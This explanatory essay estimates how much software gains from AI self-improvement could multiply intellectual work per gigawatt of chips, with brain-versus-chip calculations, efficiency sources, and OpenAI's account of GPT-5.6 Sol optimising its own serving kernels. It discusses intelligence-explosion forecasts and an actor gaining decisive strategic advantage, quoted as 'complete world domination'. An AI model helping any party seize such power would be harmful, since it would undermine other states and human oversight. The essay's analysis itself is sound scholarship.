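# How a self-improving AI could get far more intelligence from each gigawatt, and what that could do to the global balance of power

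## The forecast and the terms needed to follow it

Self-improving AI here means AI systems that contribute to the research behind their successors. AI runs in data centres, whose size engineers measure in gigawatts of electrical power. Under one forecast, better software could multiply the intellectual work done per gigawatt, perhaps by factors of thousands or more. By the end of that process, a system running on a small share of the world's chips would do more intellectual work than all of humanity, and whoever controlled it could gain power over every other state.

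The words "small share" matter because no AI company owns most of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a large stock of AI computing power that the leading laboratories are not using, although OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. By the forecast's reasoning, a company could do without that additional computing power if it had better software for the chips it already has.

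### Where the idea comes from

The underlying argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

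Good's argument leaves out the main issue in the present debate, which is how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Progress accelerates if difficulty rises more slowly than the machines' ability, but it slows down if difficulty rises faster, even though each machine can still design a better one. Good's forecast was also too early, since in the same paper he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

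According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by late 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites an independent evaluator's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled in a year. Whether this is the start of Good's explosion is disputed. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) collects the replies of sceptics, who argue mainly that AI research gets harder and more expensive as it advances.

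### Five claims in a chain

The forecast joins five claims:

1. Electricity runs chips, so a given supply of power supports a given amount of computation.
2. Software determines how much useful thinking comes out of that computation.
3. AI systems can improve the software.
4. The improvement can speed itself up, because better software makes for more and better AI researchers.
5. The resulting lead can become power over others.

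Any of these can be wrong even if the others are right. Running chips on electricity is plain engineering, but it is much less clear how many computer operations match a given amount of human thought, and an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Software gains are real, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that many of the measured gains appeared only because companies were training on ever more chips at the same time. If so, someone with a fixed number of gigawatts would see smaller gains.

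AI systems may also be able to do most of the research but not all of it. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Even with full automation, progress might not accelerate, because discoveries could get harder faster than the automated workforce grows. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI self-improvement many times with different plausible inputs in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and it became self-sustaining in 49% of the runs.

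Whether a lead in AI becomes power depends on matters outside computer science, such as how soon rivals copy the software and how much a state can do with superior thinking when it still has to build things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, in which an actor's advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes this definition and examines whether a country could reach that position through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a long paper by RAND, an American policy institute that advises the government, on how the United States might secure a geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence.

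The whole forecast is less likely than any single claim in it, because all five must be true. If someone gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, provided the earlier ones are, the forecast has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Partial outcomes still matter. If AI research becomes automated but never accelerates, the world still gets very capable AI, but later, and rivals have longer to respond. A state could also gain a dangerous lead without the feedback loop, by owning far more chips.

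### Gigawatts and operations

A watt measures the rate of energy use, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips in its records would draw over ten gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. One gigawatt is therefore about a fifth of the city's average use.

Chips use less than half of the power an AI data centre draws. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), which reports on a Stanford study, says the world's AI data centres drew 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips took about 11.8. A "gigawatt of AI" can therefore mean about two and a half times as much computing when it counts only the chips' power as when it counts the whole site's. Companies also state their own capacity in gigawatts. OpenAI's disclosures, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* relies on, put its computing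 at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later.

A chip uses electricity to do arithmetic. An operation is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the usual measure of a chip is how many operations it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2 × 10^15 (a 2 followed by fifteen zeros). That rating is for eight-bit numbers, which are stored coarsely, in eight binary digits each. Epoch AI converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their specifications with the H100's, so a chip rated at twice the speed counts as two. The rating is a maximum that chips don't reach in ordinary use.

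Quantities in this field grow so fast that researchers count in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and so on. This is convenient because orders of magnitude add when the factors multiply. For example, running software that is ten times as efficient on a hundred times as many chips adds up to a gain of three orders of magnitude.

### Efficiency and effective compute

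Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. If new software gets the same result from half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI points out that the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data also count and may account for more of the past gains than better algorithms do.

Multiplying physical computing power by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute:

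effective compute = physical computing power × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the old software has an efficiency of 1, and researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a tenth of the computation. Efficiency rises to 10, and one gigawatt of chips now does the work of ten gigawatts running the old software, with no new chips or power stations. A second tenfold gain would raise efficiency to 100. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a projection of more than nine gigawatts by 2029 for Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme. After a single tenfold gain, one gigawatt would do roughly as much work as all of Stargate running the old software.

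The last condition matters because the larger site regains its nine-to-one advantage if it adopts the new software too. A gain in efficiency creates a lead only while few sites have it, though it still raises effective compute for everyone who adopts it.

An owner can use the gain to match the old performance with less compute, or keep using all the chips and reach a higher performance. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) roughly estimates from recent history that a jump like the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. That ratio may not hold in the future.

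Effective compute also treats efficiency as one number that applies at every scale, a simplification that matters for the forecast. Under the formula, a method that is ten times as efficient on a small cluster counts as ten times as efficient on a huge one, but some methods give large gains only in large training runs. A claim that software has become "ten times as efficient" is therefore incomplete without the amount of computation used for the comparison.

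### Training, inference and experiments

AI companies use computing power for three purposes. Training compute is used to create a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast number of examples and practice tasks. Inference compute runs the finished model, whether it is answering a customer or writing code for the company's own researchers. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, typically through trial runs that compare a model with a proposed change to one without it.

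Efficiency can improve separately in training and in inference. If running a model takes a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten times as many copies, as in the one-gigawatt example. If training a model takes a tenth of the compute, the same chips can produce a more capable model, but the number of copies need not rise. Chan and colleagues, who draw this distinction, concede that nobody knows how to convert one kind of gain into the other. They note that an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace a single brilliant one, in which case a simple headcount would understate the value of better models. The problem also affects the measurements, because existing estimates of how readily research effort improves efficiency use training efficiency, while the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on inference efficiency.

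*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI performance as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, performance depends on training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, which grows with the compute spent on experiments. Software progress therefore depends partly on how many chips a company has. Chips used for experiments can't also run the AI researchers who propose them, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of power must divide it between the two, and a workforce of a million automated researchers may spend much of its time waiting for results.

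### Software, chips and factories

Good did not specify which part of the machine would improve. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, though they acknowledge that the number is somewhat arbitrary and that each loop could be divided further.

In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, data and the techniques for getting more out of a finished model, and the resulting better models continue the work. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. Better chips run more and better AI, which designs still better chips. In the chip production loop, robots do all the industrial work, from mining the materials to building and operating the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality. Investment could drive this last loop before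 robots do. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled office worker. If it earned $20 an hour, or even $200, investors would spend heavily on making more.

Software can improve first, mainly because its delays are short. A company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost as soon as the model exists, using the chips it already has. Training a new leading model takes about three months, according to Davidson and colleagues, and improving a model after its main training takes much less time. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but replacing the existing chips takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was doubling about once a year when they wrote, so they infer that the industry would need roughly twelve months to produce as many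 chips as it had already made. Building a new chip factory takes years.

Software is also the easiest of the three to automate. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, stresses that an AI researcher's job is to read papers, form ideas, write code and interpret experiments, all on a computer, so progress need not wait for robotics. AI companies can also train AI on their complete records of how their own staff do this work. Chip research is harder to learn from outside because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside a few specialised firms. Many of its experiments are also physical.

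AI progress that keeps accelerating through the first loop alone, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed, is usually called a software intelligence explosion. This version is the most relevant to a fixed number of gigawatts, and it involves the fewest companies and countries because it needs no new factories. It would come first, but it might not go furthest. Davidson and colleagues describe one fairly plausible scenario in which software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and further rapid progress has to wait for better chips and new factories.

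## How much human thinking a gigawatt could match

Whether a thousandfold gain in software would be enough for the forecast depends on how much thinking today's AI chips can already do. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers make rough comparisons between people and chips, based on the energy they use, the operations they perform or the work they produce.

### Comparing energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. That is a little under a fifth of the power all human brains use.

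The 30 gigawatts is a maximum, reached only if every chip runs at its full rated power. Some of the chips had not yet been installed, and even installed chips sit idle at times. In Epoch AI's database of 96 large AI data centres, average power consumption is 60–80% of capacity.

AI's power use is growing quickly, while the total for human brains barely changes. Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites RAND research that projects AI data centres worldwide will need 68 gigawatts by 2027 and up to 327 gigawatts by 2030. At 327 gigawatts, AI would use twice as much power as all human brains combined.

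AI would be doing twice as much thinking only if chips got as much thinking out of each unit of energy as brains do. At that efficiency, one gigawatt would support 50 million minds. The figure is a useful target because the brain proves that human-level thought is physically possible on 20 watts. Estimating how close present machines come to it requires counting operations.

### Comparing operations

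In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The ones he finds plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He gives less weight to estimates that take the computing AI needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, such as part of the visual system, and scale it up to the whole brain. He also used physics to look for an upper limit. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's small power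 supply limits how much computing it can do.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. The true requirement could also be lower, because he was looking for an amount that would be enough, and the most efficient way of doing a task may be nothing like the brain's.

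Epoch AI's count from January 2026 put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, each rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. With Carlsmith's middle value, the sum is:

15 million × (2 × 10^15) = 3 × 10^22 operations per second

3 × 10^22 ÷ 10^15 = 30 million brains

8 billion ÷ 30 million ≈ 270

Software would therefore have to become about 270 times as efficient for all these chips together to match eight billion brains. On 1% of the chips, which match 300,000 brains, it would have to become about 27,000 times as efficient.

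Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a newer count of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, which lowers both numbers slightly. The table repeats the calculation for that total, using the middle brain estimate and estimates a hundred times lower and higher.

| Operations per second to match one brain | Brains matched by all chips | Gain needed on all chips | Gain needed on 1% of chips |
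|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 billion | 2 times | 200 times |
| 10^15 | 40 million | 200 times | 20,000 times |
| 10^17 | 400,000 | 20,000 times | 2 million times |

The required gain depends much more on the brain estimate than on the chip count. Going from 15 to 20 million chips lowers it by a quarter, while going from the lowest brain estimate to the highest raises it ten-thousandfold. If a brain needed 10^21 operations per second, all the AI chips in the world would match 40 people.

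On the middle estimate, a thousandfold gain in software would be more than enough using all the world's chips, but would fall short by a factor of twenty using 1% of them. On the lowest estimate, it would be more than enough even with 1%.

Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation takes. That would raise the middle estimate for all chips from 200 times to between 250 and 330 times. Growth since then would lower it. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million must have been sold that year. According to Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, manufacturers would sell about 33 million more in 2026, bringing the total to roughly 50 million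 by the end of the year. The middle estimates would then fall to 80 times on all chips and 8,000 times on 1% of them.

In Epoch AI's model of a typical mix of Nvidia chips, a gigawatt powers about 945,000 H100-equivalents, not counting electricity for cooling the building. By the same method, these match 1.9 million brains on the middle estimate. The energy comparison gave 50 million, so the brain would be about 26 times as energy-efficient as the chips. The figure also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, gets 1.11 million H100-equivalents from 946 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic with Amazon's own chips, gets 818,000 from 1,037 megawatts.

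All of these sums assume that today's software already gets one brain's worth of thinking out of 10^15 operations per second. Carlsmith's figures, however, are for a computer with the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create". If today's software gets only a tenth of a brain's worth from that much computation, it must improve 2,000-fold rather than 200-fold, and if it gets ten brains' worth, it must improve 20-fold.

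Operations are also only part of what a computer needs. Carlsmith set aside memory and the speed at which data moves around a machine, though he notes that these are often the real limit. The H100-equivalent leaves them out too. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* shows how much they can matter. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year when eight-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times.

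### What a small share amounts to

One percent of the 20 million chips is 200,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 0.2 gigawatts for the computing equipment. OpenAI passed that level during 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, and all five were well above that level. The last two columns of the table below apply the middle brain estimate to those figures.

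| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Brains matched | Gain needed to match 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 3.5 million | 2,300 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.2 million | 2,500 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.4 million | 3,400 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.0 million | 4,000 times |
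| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.2 million | 6,500 times |

If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, OpenAI had about 11% of them, SpaceXAI about 4%, and all five together about 38%. On the middle estimate, a leading developer that used all its chips for the task would therefore need a gain of a few thousandfold, rather than the 20,000-fold needed with the forecast's 1%.

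In practice, a developer would struggle to use all its chips this way. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users, so it would have to turn its customers away or get twice the gain from the research half. It also rents nearly all its chips, as Anthropic does. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which gives them some say over what the companies that rent from them do.

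OpenAI's share rose in 2025, when its computing power grew about fourfold while the world's tripled. Epoch AI considers a deliberately simple case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If that happened, the leaders would no longer have a small share, and they would need less from software than the 1% case implies.

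### Comparing output

Comparing what AI systems and people produce doesn't require knowing how brains compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the chips it has today. Their supplementary material gives the calculation.

AI models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI has enough computing power for inference to produce around 10^13 tokens a day. To find out how many tokens make up a day's work, Chan and colleagues turn to a set of AI research tasks on which models worked for up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. On average, the models wrote about 500,000 tokens per run. Dividing one number by the other gives the size of the workforce:

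10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5) tokens per researcher per day = 20 million researchers

Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction in the tokens per working day, so the result could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

The operations method gave an estimate of 3.5 million brains for OpenAI. Those brains run around the clock, while the researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate work eight hours a day, so they do the work of about 10 million people on normal hours. The two methods agree to within a factor of two. Both estimates are very uncertain, so the agreement is partly luck, but it is some evidence that the middle estimate for the brain isn't wildly wrong for today's software.

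In using the output method, Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as present ones. If they need ten times as much, the workforce shrinks to a tenth. A more fundamental problem is that the calculation counts how much the models wrote in eight hours, and a model can write 500,000 tokens without achieving what a good researcher would in that time. The result is best read as the number of researchers the chips could support if the models were good enough.

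OpenAI's disclosed capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the output method gives about 10 million researchers per gigawatt. The next table compares this estimate with those from the other two methods.

| Method | Minds matched by one gigawatt | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, if chips were as efficient as brains | 50 million | – |
| Operations | 1.9 million | 19,000 to 190 million |
| Output, in researchers working eight-hour days | 10 million | 1 million to 100 million |

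If all the world's chips, equivalent to 20 million H100s, did as well as OpenAI's, they would support about 230 million researchers. Supporting eight billion would take a 35-fold gain on all the chips or a 3,500-fold gain on 1% of them. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so the second gain could be anywhere from 350-fold to 35,000-fold.

### Copies, speed and ability

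So far we have treated efficiency gains as a way to run more minds, but they can also make each mind faster or more capable. These uses compete to some extent, because a larger model is usually more capable but takes more computation to run, so the same power supports fewer copies. Speed helps with work that has to happen in order. A hundred copies can read a hundred papers at once, but they can't start the tenth step of a proof until the ninth is finished.

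In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold gain in effective compute could provide three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a substantial increase in ability. He calls the post speculative and says this way of dividing the gain is plausible but may not be the best.

His example begins when AI can do all of an AI company's research. He guesses that the company could then run 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working at 50 times human speed. He gets the speed by multiplying a factor of five for faster thinking, three for working around the clock, two for better coordination, and two for switching between models and varying how hard they think. That makes 60, which he rounds down to 50. Together, the 20,000 copies would do as much work as a million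 researchers.

Greenblatt then supposes a millionfold gain, his middle guess for the first year after full automation. That is six tenfold steps, which together give about a thousand times as many copies, each running four times as fast. The company now has 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to four billion workers. Labour has grown 4,000-fold, and the remaining factor of 250 has gone into making each worker more capable.

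The gain in capability is the hardest part to estimate. Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit for distance from the average. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above average. He guesses that each tenfold gain adds about 1.2, partly because GPT-4 beat its predecessor GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Six such gains would put the systems about six standard deviations above the best humans, a larger gap than the one between the best person in that profession and an average colleague.

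Exams are weak evidence for a claim about research at a level no human has reached, and Greenblatt attaches "huge error bars" to the figure. He also expects extra ability to help much less in some fields than in others. The best AI researchers get far more out of a given amount of computing power than average ones, which suggests that more ability would keep helping for a while. There is nothing to measure beyond the human range, and the benefit of more ability could shrink soon after that point.

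The four billion workers in the example are only half of humanity, so the conclusion in Redwood Research's post that such systems would "vastly outcompete the whole world" on intellectual tasks depends largely on their ability. Any doubt that ability would keep rising so far above the human range is also a reason to doubt that conclusion, even if the headcount is right.

### Whether minds can be added together

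The forecast compares AI with all human intellectual work combined. That phrase has no agreed meaning, and different definitions can change the required gain by more than a factor of ten.

Eight billion brains include those of infants, people who are asleep, and people who are cooking or driving. If a billion people do intellectual work for 40 hours a week, their combined effort is about a thirty-fourth of eight billion brains running day and night. On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, the software gain that 1% of the world's chips would need to match human thinking then falls from 20,000-fold to about 600-fold. A thousandfold gain would therefore be enough to match the billion people's intellectual work, but not all eight billion brains.

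The estimate of machine thinking is probably too high as well. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that adding researchers of any kind brings diminishing returns, because people duplicate each other's work and some valuable research is hard to divide. If each doubling of the workforce raised the rate of discovery by only a quarter, a workforce a thousand times as large would make discoveries about nine times as fast. But copies also have some advantages over people, including the better coordination that Greenblatt allows for.

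Human thinking can't simply be added up either. Eight billion people have never worked on one problem, and they couldn't share what they know if they tried. For some tasks the total is meaningless, because an AI could outdo all humans combined regardless of how many brains it matches. In the board game Go, for example, Greenblatt thinks the best program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a player good enough to beat it.

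AI is likely to surpass combined human effort at different times in different fields. Greenblatt expects that a system that only matches top experts across a whole profession will be far better than them at some parts of the job. A system could therefore be worth more than all the human specialists in one field combined while still needing help in another.

Matching far less than the whole of human thought could also be enough to matter. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so multiplying one company's workforce by hundreds would take the equivalent of about a million good researchers. Even at the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, the chips OpenAI already has could match two million. The supply of chips may therefore already be large enough for the feedback loop at the centre of the forecast, but no AI system can yet do the whole of a researcher's job.

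## Where efficiency gains come from and how fast they have arrived

Some software improvements get more out of the same chip by saving training compute, and others by saving inference compute. Inference compute limits how many copies of a model a developer can run. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that inference used 60–70% of AI's electricity in 2024.

| Method | How it saves computation | What it mainly saves |
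|---|---|---|
| Better architectures and optimisers | The model learns more from each operation | Training |
| Better data | The training text has more useful content | Training |
| Activating part of a model | Only some of the model works on each token | Both |
| Training small models on large ones' outputs | A smaller model does the same job | Inference |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | The chip handles shorter numbers | Both |
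| Faster low-level code | The chip spends less time waiting | Both |

### Architectures, optimisers and model size

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with its input to predict the next token. The model's architecture is the plan for combining them. Until 2017 many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Most models since then have been Transformers, which can look back directly at every earlier token and process a whole passage in parallel during training.

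Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and Transformers and compared how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They also replaced the newer parts of a small modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer parts, such as a better way of encoding word order, each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, as did the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training.

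Developers also learned to choose better model sizes. With a fixed training budget, they can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Research from 2020 recommended putting most of any budget increase into size, but the 2022 paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction made training 3.7 times more efficient at the scale of 2023's models, assuming developers followed the first recommendation and then switched to the second.

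Some changes to the architecture save inference compute instead. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and these can fill much of a chip's memory. Meta's Llama 3 uses a design that shrinks this store. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge cites a similar design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a new optimiser, Muon, as signs that such changes were contributing more by 2025 than they had between 2022 and 2024.

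### Better data

Millidge thinks most of the progress has come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han found support for this in small models. They studied pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

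The 2019 text collection had only about nine billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole internet, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict what text would improve a model.

Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps large models less, because these models have enough capacity to learn from poor text too. The gains from filtering a fixed stock of text are also limited. Patel and Han think a factor of 3.7 understates the value of the recipes, since much of the research behind them went into keeping large training runs from failing. That work let developers use more computation, which a comparison at a fixed budget doesn't capture.

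### Partly active models and small models

An ordinary model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It can hold as much knowledge as a large model, but its training and running costs are closer to those of a small one. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier research, put the gain in training efficiency at about twofold.

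In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the inference prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mixture-of-experts models tended to offer the best value at higher levels of accuracy, but ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest levels. The researchers attribute this to experts no longer being useful below a certain size. Many of the mixture-of-experts models were also newer, so other improvements may account for part of their advantage.

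Another way to save inference compute is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore mainly saves compute when models run, and does little to reduce the compute needed to train the most capable ones.

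Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by making it smaller and training it for much longer than would give the best result for the training budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times as much training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. Reasoning models instead use much more compute per answer, because they write out long chains of working first. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as if they had used ten times the training compute. A reported gain in training efficiency can therefore hide an increase in inference compute, and vice versa.

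### Lower precision and faster code

A model trained with sixteen-bit numbers can often run on eight-bit or even four-bit ones with little loss of accuracy. These shorter, less precise numbers use less memory and take less time to move, and many chips can process more of them per second. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that cost roughly a tenth as much to run as its competitors. *Photons = Tokens* attributes the saving to lower precision and an efficient architecture, but does not give the share due to each.

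Some of this gain only brings software up to a chip's advertised speed. The H100's advertised speed is for eight-bit numbers, so a developer who moves from sixteen bits to eight is only catching up to it, and only a move below eight bits exceeds it.

Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A badly written kernel leaves the chip idle while data travels to and from memory. FlashAttention, a well-known set of kernels for Transformers, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so its benefit doesn't show up in studies that count operations. Better kernels can yield only limited gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if kernels already reach 50% of a chip's potential, they can improve by at most a factor of two.

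### GPT-5.6's work on its own software

AI systems have begun to find some of these gains themselves. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, improved the software that runs it. Sol rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve customers. This and its other kernel work cut the total cost of serving the model by 20%.

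Sol also improved its own speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Each correct prediction saves the main model a step. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then launched the draft model's training and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. This work raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

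OpenAI's engineers also used Sol to study how customers' requests were distributed across chips and find better ways to distribute them. The company says this "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no figure. Other savings came from the software that connects the model to its tools. An agent may call the model 30 times in one task and send it the same instructions each time, so OpenAI stores and reuses the results of processing the repeated text.

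A day later the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, by 80%, and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to years of improvements and says that Sol's contributions came "within a human-led process". The savings with published figures are too small to explain a fivefold price cut, and they come from Sol, whose price did not change. They do show an AI system doing useful research on its own efficiency, including running experiments, but the gains were tens of percent, far short of the factors of thousands in the forecast.

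### How gains combine

Small gains can add up to a large one because independent gains multiply. A 20% cut in cost means 1.25 times as much output from the same chips. If a further 15% gain applied to all of that output, the total would be:

1.25 × 1.15 ≈ 1.44

Ten rounds of the same size would give a factor of about 38.

Gains often overlap, though. The separate efficiency gains from the newer Transformer parts that Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to 21.7 times the efficiency of an LSTM. With all of those parts in place, the measured gain was 7.9 times. Patel and Han's figures for data and recipes multiply to about 44, but training with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 text was only about 15 times as efficient as training with the 2019 recipe on the 2019 text. In both cases, multiplying the separate gains overstated the total almost threefold.

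### Gains from chips, and intelligence per watt

Chips have improved alongside software, and an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that neither gain is negligible. A chip owner with a fixed supply of electricity benefits from hardware gains only by buying new chips that perform more operations per watt.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Per Watt*, tried to measure both kinds of progress together. They define the quantity in their title as:

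intelligence per watt = average accuracy (%) ÷ average power draw (watts)

One study scored AI systems by dividing the percentage of questions they answered correctly by the watts they drew. A system that answers 60% correctly on 100 watts scores 0.6, and one that does as well on 50 watts scores 1.2. The study tested more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer, using a million queries from real conversations, reasoning tasks and standard exams, and compared the best pairing of model and chip from each year. Between 2023 and 2025 the score rose 5.3-fold, or by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 (about 1.8 a year) and better chips a factor of 1.7 (about 1.3 a year).

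The measure is a limited guide to the forecast. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a model that already answers nearly everything correctly can improve its score only by drawing less power, however much more capable it becomes. The formula also leaves out time, so a system that takes twice as long over each answer at the same power gets the same score, although it uses twice the energy.

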